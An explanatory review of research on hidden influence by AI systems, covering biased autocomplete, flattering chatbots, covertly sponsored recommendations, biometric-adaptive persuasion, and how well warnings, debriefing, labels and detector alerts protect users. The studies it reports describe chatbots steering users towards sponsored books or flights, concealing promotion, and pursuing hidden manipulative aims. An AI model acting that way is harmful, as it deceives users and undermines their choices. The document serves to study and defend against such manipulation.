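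People are bad at remembering whether an idea came from them or from a chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, with a chatbot's help at some steps but not others. A week later, they had to say where each idea had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. For example, if people were right about 90% of the ideas they had developed alone, they would be right about only 31% of the ideas the chatbot had helped with but they had written up themselves.

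Remembering the source of 40 brief ideas is harder than remembering how one essay came about, and participants in the autocomplete experiment were debriefed immediately. But if the woman learns a week later that the assistant was biased, she might no longer be able to tell which of her ideas it affected.

The last mechanism is biased scanning. While writing, the woman searches her memory mainly for arguments against the death penalty because the assistant's suggestions keep leading her to them. When she gives her opinion in the survey, those arguments come to mind first. To prevent this, a warning given in advance would have to make her look for arguments for the death penalty as well. A debriefing would have to remind her of those arguments, and telling her that the assistant was biased doesn't do that. Debunking might work better because it includes the counterarguments.

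The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and Williams-Ceci says they were not designed to. A shift in views among people who accepted none of the assistant's text seems to favour biased scanning, since they had not endorsed its sentences. But if they still wrote about the topics it raised, their essays may have been one-sided enough to change their views through dissonance or self-perception. Jakesch and colleagues found more influence among people who accepted many suggestions, which fits the idea that people's own behaviour changes their minds. However, people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions.

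### Warnings that an AI system makes mistakes

Warnings have had more success when an AI system gives advice that can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people acted as doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They had to decide whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. The first 60 pictures each came with a diagnosis from a supposed AI system. The diagnosis was always wrong for one type of picture, which had a 60-to-40 split between the colours, and right for the rest. People then judged 25 more pictures without advice.

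In the first experiment, some people were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, people were given a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, "can also be biased" and can make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | With AI advice | After the advice stopped |
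|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: No AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The right-hand column shows that people had adopted the AI's bias. After its advice stopped, they kept making its particular mistake, which people who never saw the advice rarely made.

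In the first two experiments, informed people followed less of the wrong advice and took on less of the bias. Vicente and Matute recommend telling users an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker. The "20% wrong" group did better than the no-information group during the second half of the assisted pictures, but it did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group.

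In the third experiment, the general warning hardly helped while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because unwarned people then differed significantly from those who had never had advice, while warned people did not. But warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly from each other (15% against 24%).

The results of the second and third experiments are more consistent than they look. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the warning reduced errors during the assisted phase by about 12 percentage points in one (interval roughly 3 to 22) and 3 points in the other (roughly −9 to 15). The pooled reduction is about 9 points (about 1 to 16). The warning probably helps, but warned people in the third experiment still made this error eight times as often as people without AI advice.

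These warnings also seem to have helped people tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on pictures where the AI was right, so informed people were not simply rejecting its advice.

### A short lesson that led students to reject good advice

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports less success with a longer text. The researchers gave Estonian students in their last year of school an explanation of how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. A control group read only a general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

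Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, and the control group accepted 56%. The difference was not significant, but there were only 36 students. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the experiment can't show that the lesson failed to reduce over-reliance.

The lesson did make students significantly more likely to reject correct answers. They rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the control group. If anything, they became worse at telling good advice from bad. The control group accepted correct answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with only 14 points among students who had read the full text.

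Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced over-reliance on AI advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

### Does having an answer to check explain the difference?

A warning about errors gives people a reason to check. With the tissue pictures, they can check by looking more carefully, and people without AI advice got nearly all of them right. The woman writing about the death penalty can check whether a statistic is correct, but not whether her essay has reached the right conclusion.

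Research on over-reliance offers little evidence about her situation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that this research has mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers.

The maths puzzles also had right answers, but the lesson did not clearly help with those, which may be because the answers were hard to find. Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times, leaving four options to choose from. They picked the right one 22 times, or 32%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Many of them apparently could not tell that ChatGPT was wrong or work out the right answer. A warning can make such students more suspicious without helping them identify the wrong answers, which would explain why they rejected more of the correct ones.

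So whether the user can easily check an answer may matter more than whether a correct answer exists. But ease of checking doesn't explain everything. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, checking was as easy as before, yet warned people followed nearly as much wrong advice as unwarned people. They may not have bothered to look closely at 60 pictures when the AI was usually right.

A warning doesn't always need a checkable answer to work, either. Orchinik and Rand's warnings worked in conversations about gun purchases and the death penalty, which have no more of a correct answer than the essay topics do. But in those conversations, the chatbot stated a position and the user had to reply to it. Someone typing an essay can accept a suggestion, ignore it or change a few words without stating an objection.

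The studies also measured different outcomes. Vicente and Matute counted wrong decisions, while Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured opinions. A warned writer might reject many suggestions, as a warned user rejects bad diagnoses, but the assistant's arguments might still come to mind when someone asks her opinion.

### Does it help to work alone first?

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. This could counter all three mechanisms Williams-Ceci names. A woman who has written three sentences in favour of the death penalty has a record of her view from before the assistant could influence it. She has also brought her own reasons to mind, and may be quicker to notice when a suggestion contradicts them.

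In the closest test, practicing on 40 pictures without the AI gave people no detectable protection from its later errors. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 197 people did an earlier version of the tissue task, half of them starting with the AI's advice and half without it. Those who started without it misjudged 7% of the pictures on which the AI would later be wrong. Once the advice appeared, they misjudged 37%, the same rate as people who had received it from the start.

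But although these people had practised the task, each new picture came with the AI's diagnosis already above it, so they didn't form their own view first. A closer equivalent to Naaman's habit would be to have people commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Gao and colleagues mention this among the methods researchers have tried for reducing over-reliance on AI in decisions, but they did not test it for writing in their own experiment.

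Stating an opinion beforehand is evidently not enough to protect people from a biased assistant. Everyone in the second autocomplete experiment had done so weeks earlier, and the assistant still changed their minds. But they had only picked a number on a scale, which takes little thought, and they may have forgotten their answer by the time they wrote. Writing a short paragraph of reasons just before the assistant switches on might work better.

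A safeguard would also have to come before the first suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistants' influence was already visible in the opening sentence of people's posts. An assistant could stay off until the user has typed a few sentences or an outline, although people often want help most when the page is blank.

### A warning beside each suggestion

Williams-Ceci suggests that people may need help that appears alongside the biased text. A writer who reads a warning at the start has to remember it while she thinks about her topic, her wording and the next suggestion. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who read a single warning at the beginning made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first.

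A label beside each suggestion could read "This argues against the death penalty." By the fourth label, the writer would see that all the arguments had gone the same way, which she couldn't tell from any single suggestion. Labels might also help her remember later which ideas came from the assistant. In related work on search engines by Epstein and Robertson, cited by Vicente and Matute, alerts about biased results led people to search more thoroughly. But a search page shows other results to choose from, while autocomplete usually offers one continuation at a time.

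None of these studies tested such labels with a writing assistant. Keeping a warning in view may not be enough, since the sycophancy banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested stayed on screen throughout the conversation. People could also start to ignore frequent labels. The assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues made a suggestion about a second and a half after each pause, so even a five-sentence post could bring up a dozen labels.

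A warning about bias also depends on someone knowing which way each suggestion leans. A company that had biased its assistant on purpose would have little reason to say so, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can favour one side by accident, in ways that vary by user and topic. A general test of the model wouldn't solve this. Gao and colleagues based their charts on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions, but when they checked the suggestions people saw, most were neutral towards the values those questions covered. A label based on the charts would often have warned writers about a bias that the suggestion didn't contain.

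## Which protections could work when the influence is hidden?

Even if every suggestion were perfectly labeled, a writer who knew that a sentence argued against the death penalty would still have to judge how much it had changed her view and correct for that. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what this kind of correction requires. Their account helps explain why a warning can work in a debate but fail when someone is writing an essay.

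### What does it take to undo an influence?

Wilson and Brekke used the term mental contamination for cases where a person ends up with a judgement she doesn't want because of mental processing she was unaware of or couldn't control. To correct the judgement, she has to notice the influence, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it pushed her, and be able to adjust. Stafford (2016) redrew this series of steps as a diagram in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*.

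The writer can fail at any of these steps. She may believe that the essay contains only her own ideas. If she notices that the assistant favors one side, she may not mind, because its arguments seem good. If she does mind, she can't tell whether it shifted her opinion by 2 points or by 20.

Adjusting a judgement also takes attention. Gilbert and Osborne, in *Thinking Backward*, studied people who had been too busy to correct their first impressions of someone. These people corrected the impression later in one experiment, but not always in another. Someone composing a sentence is similarly busy.

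Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a bias. In some experiments awareness removed the bias entirely, and in others people corrected too little (quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias*, 2010). These mixed results make sense if the experiments differed in which steps people could complete.

### Correcting by the wrong amount

People can also correct too much. In *The Flexible Correction Model*, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty propose that people adjust their judgements to fit their own beliefs about a bias. They can't observe the bias itself, so the accuracy of the correction depends on those beliefs.

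Suppose the writer's opinion would have been 50 on a 100-point scale without the assistant. The table uses invented numbers to show her final opinion if she subtracts the shift she believes the assistant caused.

| Actual push | Push she believes in | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 15 | 45 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |

If a user adjusts her judgment by 10 points to correct for a bias the assistant doesn't have, she introduces a 10-point bias of her own. A warning shown on every AI system, biased or not, risks causing this error.

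People can also misjudge the direction of an influence. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, criticised earlier studies for apparently assuming that a context always pulls judgements towards itself. It can also push them away. For example, an ordinary restaurant can seem worse after an excellent one, and the right correction is then to rate it higher. Chatbot users seem prone to this kind of mistake, since Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people see bias in disagreeable chatbots but not in flattering ones.

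### Messages written to suit the reader

A campaign can hide how it chose a message even when the message is visible. It might show one voter an ad about tradition and another an ad about new ideas, depending on their personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a pop-up that revealed this tailoring.

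In three studies, 1,767 people rated the persuasiveness of real political advertisements from Facebook on a five-point scale. Some suited the rater's level of openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Half of these came with the pop-up, which in the later studies said the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

People rated the tailored advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others. The pop-up lowered the ratings by 0.03 points in two studies and 0.06 in the third. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up made no practical difference, because their equivalence tests ruled out effects larger than 0.126 points. But that limit is more than half of the advantage from tailoring in every study, so a pop-up that removed most of the advantage might also have counted as negligible.

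In the three studies combined, the advantage of about 0.18 points shrank by about 0.04 (interval roughly 0.00 to 0.08) with the pop-up, so the pop-up may have removed around a quarter of a very small effect. Participants rated how persuasive an advertisement seemed, and their opinions on the issues might have shown a different pattern.

The pop-up helped people notice the tailoring but gave them little reason to object to it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the information about their personality came from surveys they had answered, which is less objectionable than secret profiling.

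People can learn to spot tailoring without a pop-up. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) asked British women which beauty advertisements, each written for either extraverts or introverts, were targeted at them. Women who had first filled in a short questionnaire about their own extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had answered questions about technology. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without a score, but reading a description of extraversion did not.

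This fits the earlier finding by Sagarin and colleagues that a warning works better once people see that it applies to them. However, the researchers had asked the women to look for targeting and did not measure whether spotting it made the advertisements less persuasive.

### Sponsors inside a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can work an advertisement into its advice, whereas advertisements on a search page usually occupy their own space. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot that either contained no advertising or put personalised product recommendations into its answers, with or without a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% of people noticed no advertisements.

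People found answers with undisclosed advertising more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. When the advertising was disclosed, they trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Few clicked on the disclosure to learn more, and several instead asked the chatbot about the advertising, so they relied on the system that was promoting the products.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured how much a hidden sponsor can influence which books people choose through a chatbot. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% noticed any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide the promotion reduced the share who noticed to 14.6%, but also reduced the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%, so a persuader apparently has to give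 up some influence to stay hidden.

The way the chatbot promoted books helps explain why so few people noticed. Its praise for sponsored books did not predict people's choices, perhaps because it praised nearly all of them. The strongest predictors were the caveats it added to other books and its flat descriptions of them. These are only correlations, but they suggest that to detect the promotion, a buyer would have to notice what the chatbot had failed to say about the alternatives.

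People who noticed a bias could usually tell which products it favored. In the group with open promotion, about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. So for most people, the difficulty was noticing the bias at all.

Yet the combination of a warning and "Sponsored" labels, which should have solved that problem, reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points (interval roughly −1 to 12.5). If influence is measured against the chatbot that described books neutrally, the combination removed about a sixth of it, and at most a little over a third. The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled groups is also weaker evidence than a normal experiment because the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

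The labels may have told people which books had a sponsor without making them suspicious of the chatbot's descriptions. Even in the labelled group, the accuracy score for identifying promoted products was only 35.1%, with people who reported no bias counted as zero.

### A chatbot that reads its user's body

Watches and headsets can give a chatbot signals that its user never chose to send. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through the session.

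Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it was sensing. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it was sensing (interval 0.06 to 1.07). After the disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but people's opinions moved about as much as before.

Here too, disclosure seems to change how people see a chatbot more than what they believe. The evidence is weak, though, because everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so tiredness, practice or boredom could have changed the later ratings. With 24 people, the study could also easily have missed a change in influence. It is unclear whether the signals made the chatbot more persuasive, because the comparison conversations lacked both the sensing and the instruction to adapt.

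Such a disclosure may be hard to use. One participant knew about the sensing but said they couldn't tell, while talking to the chatbot, how it was using the signals. The chatbot argued openly for its side, but nobody could tell which sentences would have been different without the signals, or how much difference the signals made.

### What does each protection require?

Forewarning works when people can recognise the influence as it happens and have something to object to, as in a debate. A biased writing assistant usually meets neither condition. A flattering chatbot agrees with users openly but gives them nothing to argue against. When a system has a hidden sponsor, users can see the product it recommends but may see nothing wrong with the recommendation. Researchers have tested warnings on all three kinds of system, with weak or uncertain results.

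**Refuting arguments in advance** requires knowing which arguments are coming. This is possible for a writing assistant if the topic is familiar. The main arguments about the death penalty are old, for example, and a writer who had just read replies to them would have both sides in mind when the suggestions started. That might counter the one-sided search for arguments that Williams-Ceci proposed as a mechanism, but nobody has tried it. It is much harder for a flattering chatbot, since nobody else can prepare replies about a user's quarrel with her sister. It is hardly possible for a hidden sponsor, since someone would have to prepare replies for every product that might be promoted, and the catalogue in the shopping experiment had 5,495 books.

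**Teaching users to spot the techniques** works only if the techniques show in the text and the user remembers to look for them. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues tested this in *AI Watchdog* (2026) with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used one of five techniques, such as flattering the user, favouring one brand or slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised. Two groups read a briefing on the techniques beforehand, and one of those groups also wrote an example.

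The briefed groups followed the chatbot's steering 60.0% and 59.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who had no help. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (P = 0.073 for both). But pooling the two briefed groups gives a reduction of about 12 points (interval roughly 4 to 20), so the briefing may well have helped. Still, even the briefed groups flagged only about a tenth of the manipulative messages.

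Flattery was especially hard to catch. Across all groups, people flagged 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. That doesn't mean flattery caused them to accept, because everyone received the compliments and the suggestions may have been good. A writing assistant's one-sidedness is even harder to notice, because it appears only over many suggestions.

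**Making the source salient** can help only if people have a reason to doubt the source. Users already know that a writing assistant or a flattering chatbot is AI, so reminding them tells them nothing new. Naming a sponsor is more useful because it reveals a vested interest, but the company has to disclose the sponsor.

**Debriefing** works only if people know which choices or beliefs to reconsider. This is easiest with a sponsor, because the debriefing can name the product. In the three shopping groups where the chatbot had promoted books, about a third of people at first kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Learning about the promotion lowered that share by about 5 percentage points. They couldn't exchange the book for a different one, so this doesn't show how many would have chosen differently. Debriefing is harder for a writer, because the assistant's arguments are mixed with her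 own. A user of a flattering chatbot would need to hear the considerations it had left out.

The table shows whether each kind of system meets the requirement. "Tested" means researchers have tried the protection on such a system, and "inferred" means the entry is based on reasoning alone.

| Protection | Writing assistant | Flattering chatbot | Chatbot with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Mostly unmet. Tested: no reliable reduction | Mostly unmet. Tested: little or no clear reduction | Partly met. Tested with labels: small, uncertain reduction |
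| Refuting arguments in advance | Met on familiar topics. Inferred | Unmet. Inferred | Unmet. Inferred |
| Teaching techniques | Mostly unmet. Inferred | Partly met. Tested only among other techniques: possible reduction | Partly met. Tested only among other techniques: possible reduction |
| Making the source salient | Unmet by an AI label. Inferred | Unmet by an AI label. Tested: no detectable effect | Met if the label names the sponsor's interest. Tested only with a warning |
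| Debriefing | Mostly unmet. Tested: no reliable reduction | Mostly unmet. Inferred | Partly met. Tested: a few people gave up their choice |

### Why didn't it help to name the chatbot's side?

If people need to know the direction of an influence to resist it, a warning that names the chatbot's side should work better than one that doesn't. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment on political conversations, naming the side had no detectable advantage, although the comparison was imprecise.

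The likely reason is that the chatbot revealed its side once it began to argue. Even people who started near the middle of the scale, who couldn't have guessed its side beforehand, had at least three exchanges to work it out. But the article's main text reports no measure of whether they did, so this explanation is an inference.

The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offers some support. They presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so participants had a strong clue to the chatbot's side even without a disclosure. The full disclosure still halved persuasion. It also raised participants' awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. When the chatbot's side is already clear, a warning may work by getting people to notice the attempt and want to resist it.

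With an open argument, people can also avoid the hardest step in Wilson and Brekke's account, which is estimating how far an influence has moved them. The writer who learns about the bias after finishing her essay has to make that estimate, whereas someone who rejects a weak argument when she hears it does not.

On this view, naming the side the AI favors should matter more when that side is hard to see. No experiment with a biased writing assistant has compared warnings that name the direction of the bias with warnings that don't. The shopping study is somewhat discouraging, because its labels identified the promoted products and most people chose one anyway. One could defend the account by saying that those people didn't want to correct for the influence, but almost any failed warning fits an account with several steps if researchers can decide afterwards which step was missing. They would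 have to measure each step separately to find out.

### Warnings that arrive with the influence

A warning beside a manipulative sentence can help users notice the influence and see which way it pushes them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

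About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it showed a tag under each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure used. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, an explanation of the tactic, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

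People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The difference, adjusted for topic, was 12.1 points (interval 7.9 to 16.3). The interface removed a larger share of the shift than the general warnings did in political conversations, though the topics and chatbots were different.

People could benefit from DISARM without confronting the chatbot. Users disputed what it said in 28.4% of their messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%, and 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance. As in many of these experiments, though, they reported their beliefs right after learning that the chatbot was manipulative, so some may have been reluctant to admit that it had persuaded them. The study used only manipulative chatbots, so it didn't test whether users would still accept good advice.

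The biggest obstacle to using DISARM outside an experiment is that it needs to know which tactic the chatbot chose. The researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A company hiding its chatbot's influence would not disclose this. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier barely agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11).

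Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a system in which a separate AI model read the text of the conversation. When it detected one of the five techniques, a cartoon dog barked and asked the user to reconsider. People who could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, 18 percentage points less often than people without help (interval roughly 8 to 28). At one point the chatbot favoured a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warnings.

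Making people write a reply to each warning did not improve the result. That group followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, though each had only 30 people.

The dismissible warnings did not lead people to flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. People may have seen no reason to flag a message that already had a warning. The lack of any increase in reported manipulation is harder to explain, but the warnings may have prompted people to compare the options without changing their view of the chatbot.

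The detector probably did better than the one Smith and colleagues tried because its task was easier. The chatbot was instructed to behave in recognisable ways, such as describing one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in one plain sentence. Smith and colleagues had deliberately made theirs subtle.

Even so, about a third of the alerts shown to people with dismissible warnings appeared where the script contained no manipulation. Human judges found manipulation in only 2% of such places, so most of these alerts were probably false alarms. They could lead users to reject sound advice, just as the writer in the invented example corrected for a push that never happened. The main measure of behaviour couldn't detect such rejections because it counted only choices that followed an attempt to steer.

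### Leaving less room for the influence

Some protections don't depend on the user noticing the influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested what happens when users ask for a recommendation in a different form. It builds on earlier research in which most of 23 AI models, after a gentle instruction from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

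One protection is a request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that asks the model for a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, making it harder for a model to pass over the cheaper flight.

These tests measured what the models recommended, not what people bought. An operator could also respond by telling its model to leave the cheaper flight out of the table. But a user can make the same request every time, even when she suspects nothing, and she doesn't have to estimate how much a recommendation has influenced her.

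Similar requests might help with other kinds of hidden influence. For example, someone who has quarrelled with her sister could ask a chatbot for the strongest case for each side. Wei and colleagues want users to be able to switch off adaptation to their bodily signals without losing the service, which would remove that influence rather than just disclose it. Autocomplete is harder to deal with because it offers text before the user asks for anything. Its designers could have it offer two continuations that argue for different sides, so that the writer sees a choice.
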